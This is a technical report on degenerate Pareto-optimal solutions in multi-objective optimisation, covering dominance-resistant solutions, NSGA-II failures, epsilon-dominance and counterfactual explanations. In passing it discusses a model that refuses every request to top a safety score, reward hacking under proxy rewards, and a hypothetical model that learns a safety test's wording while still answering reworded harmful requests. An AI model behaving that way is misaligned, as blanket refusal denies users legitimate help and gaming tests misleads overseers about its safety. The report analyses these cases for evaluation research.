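# Degenerate Pareto-optimal solutions in multi-objective training and evaluation of AI models

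## What Pareto dominance compares and what it ignores

In the training and evaluation of AI models, a degenerate solution is a candidate that survives a comparison on several criteria because it does very well on one of them, although it fails on the rest and no intended user would accept it. For example, a language model that refuses every request never gives dangerous advice, but it gives no useful advice either. Pareto dominance, a common rule for comparing candidates, does not eliminate such solutions.

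The rule exists because developers usually want more than one thing from a model. An *objective* is a quantity on which they score candidates, such as accuracy, brevity, safety or speed. Most objectives are *proxies*, measurable scores that stand in for what the developers want. For example, the share of harmful test prompts that a model refuses stands in for its safety in use. A *solution* is whatever is being scored, whether a trained model, a setting of its parameters or a single answer.

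The simplest way to rank solutions on several objectives is by *weighted sum*, which multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and ranks the highest total first. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, object that the weights are usually arbitrary and that one set of weights covers only one possible trade-off. They note that most people would consider a classifier's error rate more important than its size, but would struggle to justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33.

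Pareto dominance compares solutions without weighting the objectives. One solution *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, when higher scores are better, u dominates v if uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every objective i and uⱼ > vⱼ for some objective j. Much of the literature minimises instead, which reverses the inequalities. A solution is *non-dominated* if no other solution in the set being compared dominates it. It is *Pareto-optimal* if no feasible solution dominates it, including solutions not yet found. The *Pareto front* is the set of objective scores of all Pareto-optimal solutions or, in a finite set, of the non-dominated ones.

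Papers often use "non-dominated" and "Pareto-optimal" interchangeably, which causes little confusion when the list of models is fixed. But testing twenty models can only show that one is non-dominated among those twenty, and a model that nobody has trained could still be better.

### Five models and two scores

Suppose a developer has five language models and scores each from 0 to 1 on safety and on helpfulness. The numbers are invented.

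| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Dominated by | Equal-weight sum | Safety weights that put it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | none | 0.890 | 0.15 to 0.62 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | none | 0.875 | 0.62 to 0.94 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.02 | none | 0.510 | above 0.94 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.97 | none | 0.685 | below 0.15 |
| E | 0.88 | 0.79 | A and B | 0.835 | never |

Only E is dominated, because A and B are each safer and more helpful than E. Among the other four, the safer of any two is also the less helpful, so neither dominates the other. C therefore remains Pareto-optimal even though it refuses almost everything.

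This result is odd if the aim is to find a model worth using. E is only slightly worse than A on both objectives and would serve most users well, whereas C would serve nobody. With equal weights, E scores 0.835 and C scores 0.510, and E stays ahead until safety carries about 87% of the weight. But E is excluded because A dominates it, and C isn't compared unfavorably with E because neither dominates the other.

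Pareto dominance ignores the size of the differences between scores. C could have any helpfulness score from 0 to 0.78 and every result in the table would stay the same, because only the order of the scores on each objective counts. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaussian to stable and back*, a mathematical study of random points, use the same property: stretching or squeezing each scale without changing its order leaves every dominance relation unchanged. This is convenient when the objectives have incomparable units, such as seconds and percentages, but it also means that a gap of 0.78 counts for no more than a gap of 0.01.

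Pareto dominance ignores the *exchange rate* between two solutions, which is the amount of one objective lost for each unit gained on another. Moving from A to B gains 0.05 of safety and loses 0.08 of helpfulness, a rate of 1.6. Moving from B to C gains the same 0.05 and loses 0.78, a rate of 15.6. Dominance doesn't rule out either move, though a developer might accept the move to B and would surely reject the move to C.

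Dominance also ignores which objective matters more. Doyle-Finch and Freitas describe a search that minimises both the error rate and the size of a predictive model. In this search, a tiny model with a large error tends to remain non-dominated for many rounds, although no user would accept it. Dominance avoids arbitrary weights, but without weights the user cannot specify that error matters more than size.

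### Why the best on one objective stays

C's survival has nothing to do with the particular numbers. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let s score strictly higher on objective j than every other solution in the set.
2. A solution that dominated s would have to score at least as high as s on j, and none does.

The other objectives never enter the argument, so the scores on them can be as bad as one likes.

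A model with the top score on one objective can still be dominated if another model ties it. If another model scored (1.00, 0.03), it would match C on safety and beat it on helpfulness, so it would dominate C. The developer would gain very little, since the replacement refuses almost as often. When several solutions share the top score on an objective, at least one of them remains on the front.

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) provides a real example in its comparison of language models from 2023 and 2024 on published trustworthiness tests. One of the test suites, TrustLLM, covers 21 models and six characteristics. In the averaged scores, the 12-billion-parameter version of the open model Open-Assistant ranks first on fairness but last on both truthfulness and machine ethics. Because it ranks first on fairness, no other model in the set can dominate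 it.

The solution that scores best on any one objective is therefore always on the front. Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2026), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, count at most one such point per objective. When these points are unwanted, they are few enough to inspect by hand, with at most eight models for eight objectives. The rest of the front can also contain unwanted solutions, and it grows much faster as objectives are added.

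### How the front grows with the number of objectives

Ties aside, adding an objective never removes a solution from the front, because any solution that dominates it on the longer list of objectives would also dominate it on the shorter one. For random scores, one can calculate how much the front grows.

Take n solutions with scores drawn at random, each objective independent of the others and without ties. Write A(n, k) for the expected number of non-dominated solutions when there are k objectives. With one objective there is a single best, so A(n, 1) = 1. For more objectives, sort the solutions from best to worst on the last one. The solution in place i can lose only to the i − 1 solutions ahead of it, because everything behind it is worse on the last objective. It survives exactly when it is non-dominated among the first i on the remaining k − 1 objectives. By symmetry the chance of that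 is A(i, k − 1)/i. Adding up these chances gives

A(n, k) = A(1, k − 1)/1 + A(2, k − 1)/2 + … + A(n, k − 1)/n.

For two objectives this is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With 1,000 solutions the recursion gives:

| Objectives | Expected non-dominated solutions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 8 | 537 |
| 10 | 765 |

Steinle simulated the three-objective case with 1,000 random "models" and found 30 on the front. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives an approximation for the size of the front when the number of models, n, is large. With k objectives, it is (ln n)^(k−1)/(k−1)!, where ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation is somewhat low for 1,000 models (about 24 with three objectives), but it shows that going from k to k+1 objectives multiplies the size of the front by roughly (ln n)/k.

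With enough objectives, Pareto dominance stops eliminating any solutions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that one random solution is at least as good as another on all k objectives with probability 2^(−k), a factor of one half for each objective. Since n solutions form n(n − 1) ordered pairs, the expected number of dominating pairs is n(n − 1)/2^k. Ilienko and Jin prove that the change from some dominated solutions to none occurs when k is near 2.885 ln n. This is about 20 objectives for 1,000 solutions, where the expected number of dominating pairs falls to 0.95, and about nine objectives for a leaderboard of 21 models.

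Real scores are not independent. A stronger model tends to do better on many tests at once, which makes dominance more common, while conflicting objectives make it rarer. In Steinle's data, 11 of the 21 models on TrustLLM are Pareto-optimal, whereas independent scores on six characteristics would leave about 17. On the other suite, DecodingTrust, which has eight models and eight characteristics, seven are Pareto-optimal, against an expected 7.8. Assuming independence therefore overstates the size of the front, but not by enough to make dominance a useful filter.

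Steinle then tested how many models on the Pareto front could be anyone's first choice. He sampled up to 100 million random sets of weights and recorded which model had the highest weighted sum for each. Only five of the 11 models on the TrustLLM front and four of the seven on the DecodingTrust front ever came first. He concludes that being on the front is a poor standard for trustworthiness. That conclusion seems right but limited.

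A Pareto-optimal model can lose under every weighting without being degenerate. Steinle found the result somewhat surprising, expecting every Pareto-optimal model to win somewhere given enough samples. But suppose three solutions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). None dominates another. Under any weights that add up to 1, the balanced solution totals 0.45, while the better of the two extremes totals at least 0.5, so one of the extremes always wins. C likewise comes first whenever safety carries more than 94% of the weight. Replacing dominance with a weighted sum does not by itself get rid of degenerate solutions, because the sum can rank a useless extreme above a usable compromise.

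### Three things called degenerate

Mathematicians use "degenerate" to describe a whole Pareto front, whereas this report uses it for individual solutions. With m conflicting objectives, the front normally has m − 1 dimensions, so it is a curve for two objectives and a surface for three. If some objectives are redundant, it has fewer dimensions, and Zhen, Li and colleagues call such a front degenerate in *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts*. Every solution on a degenerate front may still be acceptable.

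When applied to a single solution, the label covers three situations with different causes. Model C could be in any of them, and we can't tell which from its two scores alone.

Perfect safety may require giving up almost all helpfulness, so that no feasible model scores 1.00 on safety and more than 0.02 on helpfulness. C is then an *extreme optimum*, a Pareto-optimal point with a terrible exchange rate between the objectives. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026), in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, call such parts of a front "practically irrelevant" and observe that they often lie near the points that are best on a single objective. A test problem in Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), *The dilemma between eliminating dominance-resistant solutions and preserving boundary solutions*, shows how steep these regions can get. It has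 two objectives, both to be minimised, and the fourth roots of their scores add up to 1 along the front. The middle of the front is at (0.0625, 0.0625), a point near one end is at (0.0001, 0.656), and the end itself is at (0, 1). Moving from the second point to the third improves one objective by 0.0001 and worsens the other by 0.344, a rate of more than 3,000 to one. All these points are Pareto-optimal, so more searching will not find anything that dominates them. Only a limit on acceptable exchange rates, or a person's judgement, can exclude the extreme ones.

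Alternatively, a model scoring (1.00, 0.60) may be feasible, but nobody has trained it. In that case C is non-dominated among the five but not Pareto-optimal. When such a solution is far from the true front and hard to dominate, it is called a *dominance-resistant solution*, a term from *Failure of Pareto-based MOEAs* (Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi, 2001). The paper gives an example with three objectives to minimise: x², (x − 20)² and y², where x and y are each between −50 and 50. The first two conflict, so any x from 0 to 20 is a reasonable compromise. The third conflicts with neither, so y should be 0.

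The point x = 8, y = 40 scores (64, 144, 1600), which is very poor on the third objective. The point x = 12, y = 6 scores (144, 64, 36) and is plainly the better choice, but it does not dominate the first point, because 144 is worse than 64 on the first objective. Any change in x makes one of the first two objectives worse, so a point can dominate the first only if its x is exactly 8 and its y is closer to zero. A random step in the search will almost never land on such a point. About a fifth of the search space is similarly hard to dominate. The populations of evolutionary algorithms that select by dominance, such as the widely used NSGA-II, can therefore fill up with these points.

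*Weak Pareto Boundary* (Zheng, Deng and Wang, 2025) measures how hard a solution is to dominate by its degree of dominance resistance, which is 1 divided by the probability that a randomly sampled solution dominates it. This value is infinite for solutions that are weakly Pareto-optimal but not Pareto-optimal. Some feasible solution dominates them, but none is strictly better on every objective. The point x = 8, y = 40 is one example.

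Extreme optima and dominance-resistant solutions can look identical in a table of scores. Both can be excellent on one objective and terrible on another, with no other solution in the table dominating them. Wang and colleagues tested methods that remove the resistant ones. Some let one solution dominate another if it would do so after a small bonus on every objective, while others mix a little of each objective into the rest. On the steep front described above, four of the six algorithms returned only points near the centre. The researchers count the missing ends as a real loss, since a decision-maker who cares mostly about one objective may want an end point. Their view is reasonable, because whether an extreme optimum is degenerate depends on who it is meant for. A spam filter for a children's hospital might reasonably make an extreme trade-off that a general assistant should not.

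The third possibility is that the objectives are at fault. A *proxy optimum* does as well as possible on the measured scores but fails the goal that the scores stand in for. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, adopt a formal test from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies (ways for the model to behave) in opposite orders. Training on the proxy can then make the model worse. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the typical symptom, a combined reward that rises while the accuracy of the answers falls. Classical multi-objective methods treat the stated objectives as the actual goals. Li and colleagues instead judge training against a true reward that the optimiser does not know, and they note that Pareto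 optimality among the measured rewards is not sufficient by that standard.

C would be a proxy optimum if it earned its perfect safety score by refusing everything on the test and some of those refusals did harm, for example to a person asking how to treat an overdose. But a proxy optimum need not have extreme scores. A sixth model might learn the phrasing of the safety test, refuse those prompts, and answer the same requests when users word them differently. It might score (1.00, 0.95). It would then dominate A, B, C and E, come first under almost any weights, and have excellent exchange rates. No rule that uses only the two scores could reject it, because the scores don't show that it answers the reworded requests.

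## Evolutionary search that keeps bad solutions

Dominance-resistant solutions do more damage inside a search than in a finished table of scores, because a search builds new solutions from the ones it keeps. The problem is best documented in evolutionary algorithms, which keep a *population* of solutions, combine and alter its members to make new ones, discard the worse ones and repeat. The best-known version for several objectives is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*.

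### How NSGA-II chooses what to keep

NSGA-II starts with N random solutions and makes N offspring from them. Each round then has five steps:

1. Pool the N parents and the N offspring.
2. Sort the pool into successive fronts. The first front holds the non-dominated solutions. Set these aside, and the non-dominated solutions among the remainder form the second front, and so on.
3. Fill the N places in the next population front by front, until a front is too big for the places left.
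4. Give those last places to the members of that front with the largest *crowding distance*, a measure of how isolated a solution is.
5. Draw two survivors at random and make a parent of the one from the better front or, if they share a front, the one with the larger crowding distance. Repeat, then combine the parents and add small random changes to make N new offspring.

Crowding distance is meant to give the user a wide choice of trade-offs. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the members of a front by score and divides the gap between each member's two neighbours by the objective's range. A member's crowding distance is the sum of these values across all objectives. The members with the lowest and highest scores on any objective get an infinite distance, so they always come first.

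For example, among the five invented models from the previous section, A, B, C and D form the first front, and E forms the second.

| Model | Gap on safety | Gap on helpfulness | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 | 0.17/0.95 = 0.18 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.10/0.60 = 0.17 | 0.86/0.95 = 0.91 | 1.07 |
| C | end point | end point | infinite |
| D | end point | end point | infinite |

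If the next population had room for only two models, NSGA-II would keep C, which refuses almost everything, and D, which is the least safe. It would discard A and B, the two that most users would want.

The infinite distance is not the only cause. Purshouse and Fleming (2003), in *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, instead gave each end point the largest gap found among the other solutions on that objective. With that change, C and D would each score 1.82, still far ahead of A. Any solution far from the others has large gaps around it, and a terrible score on one objective can easily put it there.

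Since crowding distance only breaks ties, it does little harm while dominance separates good solutions from bad ones. But adding objectives enlarges the front, which makes ties common. Purshouse and Fleming drew random populations of 100 solutions to DTLZ2, one of a family of test problems that allow any number of objectives. About 30% of the solutions were non-dominated with three objectives and about 80% with twelve. Once NSGA-II ran, the share rose to 100% within about ten rounds, even with three objectives. When the whole population is in the first front, crowding distance alone decides which members become parents.

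### Where the idea of dominance resistance came from

Ikeda and colleagues, who named dominance-resistant solutions in a 2001 conference paper, disputed the assumption that a solution must be nearly optimal if few others can dominate it. They ran two kinds of algorithm on their three-objective problem, whose optimal solutions all have y = 0. The first selected solutions by dominance and removed the most crowded one when the population was full. Its population ended up scattered over the whole band from y = −50 to y = 50. The second ignored dominance and used simulated predators, each of which removed the solution within reach that scored worst on a single objective. Its solutions gathered near y = 0. The dominance-based algorithm had done better on an ordinary two-objective problem.

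Ikeda and colleagues also proved that the same trouble arises whenever a problem's objectives split into two blocks that depend on separate variables. In their example, x² and (x − 20)² depend only on x, and y² depends only on y. If a solution is optimal in the first block, another solution can dominate it only by matching all its scores in that block exactly and doing better in the second. The search can therefore keep a solution with very bad scores in the second block. Ikeda and colleagues left open whether such solutions cause serious trouble in real applications.

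Purshouse and Fleming then measured how much of the harm comes from crowding distance by comparing NSGA-II with a copy that broke ties at random instead of using crowding distance. They ran both on DTLZ2 with three, six and twelve objectives. For both mutation and crossover (the combining of two parents), they tried 144 combinations of how often and how strongly the algorithm changed solutions. With six or twelve objectives, some settings left NSGA-II further from the true front than the random population it started from. This never happened with the copy.

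Their explanation is that with many objectives, few offspring dominate their parents, but many are non-dominated. The search then has little to guide it towards the front, while selection by crowding distance keeps favouring remote solutions. In support of this, the two versions behaved alike when the settings made most offspring exact copies of their parents, which reduced the crowding distances to zero. Each setting had only one run, so any single result is weak evidence, but neighbouring settings gave similar results. NSGA-II could still do well on twelve objectives with the right settings. Earlier researchers' crossover settings suited three objectives but looked unsuitable for twelve.

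In *Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm Based on Dominance and Decomposition*, Li et al. later extended the criticism to most methods for keeping a population diverse. Li's co-authors include Deb, the lead author of the NSGA-II paper.

### Making the resistant region larger

If dominance-resistant solutions cause these failures, adding more of them to a problem should make NSGA-II perform worse. *Effects of Dominance Resistant Solutions* (Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three DTLZ problems, in versions with three, five, eight and ten objectives, all to be minimised.

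The only change to each problem is a penalty that sets every objective to 10,000 if all the objectives except one add up to less than a small number ε. Suppose that the first two of three objectives add up to exactly ε. A solution with a lower score on either, and no higher score on the other, would trigger the penalty. Another solution can therefore dominate this one only by matching both scores exactly and having a lower score on the third. The penalty creates a wall of these hard-to-dominate solutions along each axis, and a larger ε makes the wall wider.

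The researchers ran four algorithms 51 times on each problem. NSGA-III sorts solutions into fronts as NSGA-II does, but replaces crowding distance with preset directions in the space of objectives and spreads its solutions among them. MOEA/D splits the problem into many single-score problems, each with its own weights, and keeps the best solution found for each instead of sorting by dominance. The researchers used two versions of MOEA/D. The PBI version scores a solution by its progress along a preset direction and its distance from that direction, and the Tchebycheff version by its largest weighted shortfall on any objective.

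The table shows the average sum of the objectives on DTLZ1. The sum is 0.5 for every solution on the true front and about 551 at worst.

| Algorithm | 3 objectives, ε = 0 | 3 objectives, ε = 0.001 | 3 objectives, ε = 0.1 | 10 objectives, ε = 0 | 10 objectives, ε = 0.001 | 10 objectives, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.505 | 54.34 | 95.84 | 432.1 | 506.2 | 508.5 |
| NSGA-III | 0.502 | 0.865 | 0.896 | 0.584 | 0.977 | 1.736 |
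| MOEA/D, PBI | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| MOEA/D, Tchebycheff | 0.500 | 7.957 | 6.760 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With three objectives, NSGA-II nearly reached the front on the original problem, but the smallest change ruined its results. With ten objectives, it failed even without the change because the original problem already has solutions of this kind. An average of 432 is much closer to the worst possible value than to the best.

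The PBI version was barely affected. It can replace a resistant solution with one that does not dominate it, if the new one scores better for that search direction. The Tchebycheff score follows the dominance rule more closely, so a resistant solution near an axis is hard to replace. This explains the rise to about 8 with three objectives. With eight or ten objectives, none of the Tchebycheff version's search directions was close to an axis, and the problem disappeared.

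NSGA-II and NSGA-III use the same sorting and differ mainly in how they break ties, so the gap between their results suggests that crowding distance causes most of the damage. But NSGA-III can also lose much of its hypervolume, which is the volume of objective space that a set of solutions dominates, up to a fixed reference point (higher is better). On DTLZ3 with three objectives, an ε of 0.001 cut NSGA-III's hypervolume from 0.678 to 0.410, so the researchers' statement that they saw no clear negative effect on it is too strong. The PBI version lost almost nothing. The effect on NSGA-II also depended heavily on the problem. The same ε reduced its hypervolume from 0.641 to zero on DTLZ3, but only from 0.644 to 0.636 on DTLZ2.

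Ishibuchi and colleagues moved every objective slightly towards the average of all the objectives, replacing each score fᵢ with (1 − α)fᵢ + α × average. A very bad score on one objective then slightly worsens all the others, so the solution becomes easier to dominate. With α = 0.01, NSGA-II's hypervolume on the original ten-objective DTLZ1 rose from zero to 17.40, close to the 17.76 of the PBI version. Pang, Ishibuchi and Shang report in *NSGA-II With Simple Modification Works Well* that slight changes to the objective values also help on a wide variety of other test problems. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) instead repairs the tie-breaker itself, for problems whose solutions are strings of zeros and ones.

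Ishibuchi and colleagues conclude that dominance-resistant solutions, rather than the number of objectives, are the main reason NSGA-II fails on DTLZ. The repair is good evidence for this because it left the number of objectives unchanged. But DTLZ is unusually easy in that all its objectives share a single measure of distance from the front, so reducing that distance improves them all. The researchers therefore built a ten-objective problem without a shared distance. On that problem, the original NSGA-II, NSGA-III and the PBI version all scored zero hypervolume, while NSGA-II with α = 0.1 scored 17.70. The PBI version was almost unaffected in the table, but this may not hold for other problems.

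### Why almost nothing dominates them

Zheng and colleagues attribute dominance resistance to the shape of the space of feasible scores. They define the *weak Pareto boundary* as the set of scores that are weakly Pareto-optimal but not Pareto-optimal. In the 2001 example, it consists of the scores of solutions with x between 0 and 20 and y different from 0. Solutions close to such a boundary are hard to dominate, and how hard depends on ν, the number of objectives that cannot improve without a loss elsewhere. In the 2001 example ν is 2, because improving either x² or (x − 20)² worsens the other, while y² can improve without worsening either.

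For a solution at a small distance Δ from the boundary, the region of scores that dominate it has a volume roughly proportional to Δ^ν. A dominating solution can be better by only about Δ on each of the ν objectives, and the volume scales with the product of these margins. If the distance halves, the region shrinks to half its volume when ν = 1 and to a sixteenth when ν = 4. The derivation assumes that the search samples feasible scores evenly, which real searches don't do.

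The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Zheng and colleagues tested three algorithms with built-in defences against dominance-resistant solutions. One of them, MultiGPO, uses a relaxed form of dominance but still kept a great many of these solutions. They counted the members of MultiGPO's population near each type of boundary, over all rounds of 30 runs. On a five-objective problem with a flat front, they found 435 near the boundaries with ν = 1 and 3.9 million near those with ν = 4, although the problem has five boundaries of each type.

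### Relaxing dominance with a small margin

One common defence is *ε-dominance*, which gives a solution a small bonus before comparing it with another. When higher scores are better, u ε-dominates v if uᵢ + ε ≥ vᵢ for every objective i. Another form multiplies u's scores by 1 + ε. This ε is unrelated to the one in the DTLZ experiment. *Combining convergence and diversity in evolutionary multiobjective optimization* (Laumanns, Thiele and colleagues, 2002) uses ε-dominance to keep a search's stored solutions both close to the front and spread along it.

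For the same invented models, a bonus of ε = 0.1 raises A's scores from 0.90 to 1.00 on safety and from 0.88 to 0.98 on helpfulness. With the bonus, A is at least as good on both objectives as C, which scores 1.00 and 0.02, and D, which scores 0.40 and 0.97. A therefore ε-dominates both extreme models, and neither of them ε-dominates A. A and B ε-dominate each other, so the search also needs a rule for choosing between near-equals. A common rule divides the space of objectives into boxes of width ε and keeps at most one solution per box. The result depends on the size of the bonus. With ε = 0.03, neither A nor B ε-dominates C or D.

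The bonus also gives a random search a larger target. In the 2001 example, where lower scores are better and the bonus is subtracted, setting ε = 5 lets a rival to the point x = 8, y = 40 have any x from about 7.79 to 8.31 instead of exactly 8, provided that y is between about −40 and 40. This strip covers about 0.4% of the search space, so about one random sample in 240 would hit it, instead of almost none.

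*The Cone ε-Dominance* (2020) proposes one of several other relaxed forms of dominance and compares it with NSGA-II. Ikeda and colleagues had earlier proposed α-domination, which adds a fraction α of the other objectives to each objective before comparing solutions, so a large enough gain on one objective can outweigh a small loss on another.

### When the filter removes real solutions

The missing ends that Wang and colleagues reported are typical of an extremely convex front, which bends sharply towards the ideal point and runs almost parallel to the axes at its ends. In their steep test front from the previous section, lower scores are better. If ε is 0.01, which is 1% of each objective's range, the point (0.01, 0.219) ε-dominates every point on the front with a second score above 0.219, including the end at (0, 1). The same happens at the other end. A search that removed all these Pareto-optimal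 points would lose nearly four fifths of each objective's range.

A smaller ε would keep more of the front but make resistant solutions harder to remove. Ikeda and colleagues found the same trade-off in their first tests of α-domination. The true front of their problem runs from x = 0 to x = 20. With α = 1/100, nearly all of it qualified, but more solutions far from the front survived. With α = 1/3, the population gathered closer to the front, but only the part from x = 5 to x = 15 qualified. The repair to NSGA-II has a similar drawback. When Ishibuchi and colleagues raised α to 0.5, the algorithm's hypervolume on three-objective DTLZ2 fell from 0.644 to 0.271 because the solutions were no longer diverse.

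Ikeda and colleagues list the removal of extreme optima as a benefit, since a person might never choose them, whereas Wang and colleagues count it as a loss. The first view is reasonable for a user who would never accept the extremes. But a filter inside the search has to be set before anyone has seen the trade-offs, and loosening it afterwards does not recover the discarded solutions. Filtering after the search avoids that loss, but by then the resistant solutions may have crowded out the good ones.

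Zheng, Wang and colleagues give further evidence from a three-objective problem whose convex front has four separate pieces, one in the middle and three at the edges. For each algorithm, they show the second worst of 30 runs. MultiGPO missed one of the three edge pieces and a version of MOEA/D missed two, yet both kept many dominance-resistant solutions. The third algorithm, which selects by hypervolume, missed all three edge pieces. The researchers suspect that the first two, under their default settings, mistook solutions at the edges for dominance-resistant ones, and that the third needed more computation. All three did much better on average when the separate pieces formed a flat front.

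In a wider comparison of six algorithms on 16 problems, no algorithm was best on more than six problems. MultiGPO and the hypervolume method did best on most of the unbroken fronts, but either PREA or RVEA-iGNG did best on each of the five broken ones. On the only broken front plotted, PREA and RVEA-iGNG covered every piece but also kept some of the dominance-resistant solutions.

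## Counterfactual explanations: Pareto ranking against ordered priorities

Researchers can disagree about which solutions to a test problem are worth keeping, since the problem has no users, but some of the counterfactual explanations that a search returns are plainly useless to the people they are meant for. A *counterfactual explanation* describes the smallest change to a person's data that would alter a model's decision about them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea with the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year but would have received it on £45,000.

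"Smallest" can mean several things, so the search has several objectives. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, built a method called MOC that runs a modified NSGA-II on altered copies of the applicant's data. Doyle-Finch and Freitas use the same four objectives, and lower scores are better on all of them:

- *Validity* is the amount by which the model's predicted probability of approval falls short of 0.5. A candidate with a probability of 0.35 scores 0.15, and any candidate with 0.5 or more scores 0 and counts as valid.
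- *Distance* is the average change across all features. For a number such as income, the change is a fraction of that feature's range in the training data. For a category such as type of housing, any change counts as 1.
- *Sparsity* is the number of features that differ from the applicant's.
- *Plausibility* is the distance from the candidate to the nearest real case in the training data.

### Why changing nothing is Pareto-optimal

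One applicant in Dandl and colleagues' credit data is a 22-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months. The model gave her a 41% probability of being a good credit risk. A candidate counterfactual that changes nothing about her scores 0.09 on validity and a perfect 0 on both distance and sparsity, but it doesn't explain anything to her because she already knows that her present application fails.

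The unchanged application is an extreme Pareto optimum because another candidate would need a distance of 0 to dominate it, and only an identical copy has that distance.

Many near misses remain nondominated for a similar reason. Suppose that shortening the loan steadily raises the applicant's probability of approval. A loan of 47 months then scores slightly better on validity than one of 48 months and slightly worse on distance, and the same holds for 46 months against 47. None of these candidates dominates another until the probability reaches 50%. Unless some other change raises the probability as much with less distance, the search can return a long series of applications that the model would still reject.

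### The tiny, inaccurate model

The tiny but inaccurate model in Doyle-Finch and Freitas' earlier example survives the same way the unchanged application does. Liu, Virgolin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, measured how much room such models take up. They used NSGA-II to evolve formulas that predict a number from data. A formula's size is its number of parts, so the smallest is a single variable or constant.

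In 30 runs with populations of 500, formulas with only one part always made up more than 30% of the population, while formulas with more than 20 parts rarely appeared. The search quickly finds the most accurate one-part formula, which nothing can dominate. Exact copies of this formula don't dominate each other, so they all stay in the first front.

The copies would do little harm if they led to better formulas. To test whether they do, Liu and colleagues collected good formulas of many sizes from separate searches that optimised accuracy alone. They altered or combined these formulas and counted how often the result was more accurate than 90% of the collection. Small formulas rarely produced such offspring. The researchers therefore changed NSGA-II to limit how many formulas of each size survive, with higher limits for sizes whose offspring had recently done well. On ten datasets, the new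 version matched or beat seven existing methods in almost every comparison.

This repair keeps small formulas from crowding out the rest, but to put accuracy ahead of size, the user has to state a priority.

### Comparing candidates in order of priority

*Lexicographic comparison* works through the objectives one at a time, starting with the most important. It also needs a *tolerance threshold*, the largest difference that counts as a tie. Doyle-Finch and Freitas use a threshold of 0.01 and proceed as follows:

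1. Find the best score on the first objective and drop every candidate that is worse by more than the threshold.
2. If several candidates remain, do the same with the next objective, and continue until one is left.
3. If candidates are still tied after the last objective, repeat the comparison with a threshold of zero. If that also fails, choose at random.

Suppose that the search has found three candidates for the applicant above, with these invented scores:

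| Candidate | Validity | Distance | Sparsity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Shorter loan | 0 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Shorter and smaller loan | 0 | 0.045 | 2 | 0.03 |

None of the three dominates another. The priorities follow the order of the columns, so validity is compared first. The unchanged application is 0.09 worse than the best validity score, which exceeds the threshold, so it is eliminated. The other two tie on validity, and also on distance, because 0.050 and 0.045 differ by only 0.005. The shorter loan then wins on sparsity because it needs one change instead of two, so plausibility is not compared.

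### The experiment against MOC

Doyle-Finch and Freitas replaced MOC's dominance-based selection with this procedure and kept most of the remaining code. Their algorithm picks each parent by comparing two random members of a population of 20, and it returns the single best member of the last population. They tested two priority orders, which both put validity first and plausibility last but differed in whether distance or sparsity came second.

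The researchers trained neural networks, random forests and support vector machines on five datasets covering income, reoffending, diabetes and two kinds of credit risk. For each of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, they searched for counterfactuals for roughly 50 or more people with unfavourable predictions. All methods used the same population size and number of rounds, with settings that MOC's developers had tuned for MOC.

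They also ran every method with a stricter version of validity that includes *resilience*. If an explanation gives £50,000 as the salary needed for a loan, £55,000 should also be enough, but a complex model may reject the higher salary. To compute the resilience score, they push each changed number further in the same direction, in about ten steps, and record how far it gets before the model's decision flips back. Valid candidates then score between 0 and −1, where −1 means fully resilient.

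The table shows averages over all 30 experiments, half of them with resilience.

| Measure | MOC | Lexicographic, distance second | Lexicographic, sparsity second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid candidates | 45.2% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| Distance | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| Features changed | 1.86 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Plausibility (lower is better) | 0.042 | 0.067 | 0.069 |

The lexicographic versions returned a far larger share of valid candidates. Doyle-Finch and Freitas call the differences on the other objectives small, though MOC's candidates were about 30% closer to the applicant and nearly 40% closer to real cases. Part of MOC's lead on distance probably comes from its invalid candidates, which can stay near the applicant because they don't result in an approval. Comparing averages over valid candidates alone would have been fairer.

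The percentages are also not directly comparable, because MOC returns its whole front and the lexicographic versions return one candidate per person. For neural networks on the German credit data without resilience, MOC returned 2,355 candidates for 50 people, and 63% of them were valid. This is about 30 valid candidates per person, more than most people would want to read. The share of people for whom each method found at least one valid candidate would be more useful, but the researchers do not report it.

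Comparisons of individual candidates from the two approaches gave different results depending on the rule. Under Pareto dominance, about 90% of the pairs had no winner, and MOC won nearly all the rest. Under lexicographic comparison, the lexicographic versions won 82% and 88% of the pairs. Each approach did better under its own rule, so these comparisons cannot show which rule suits users.

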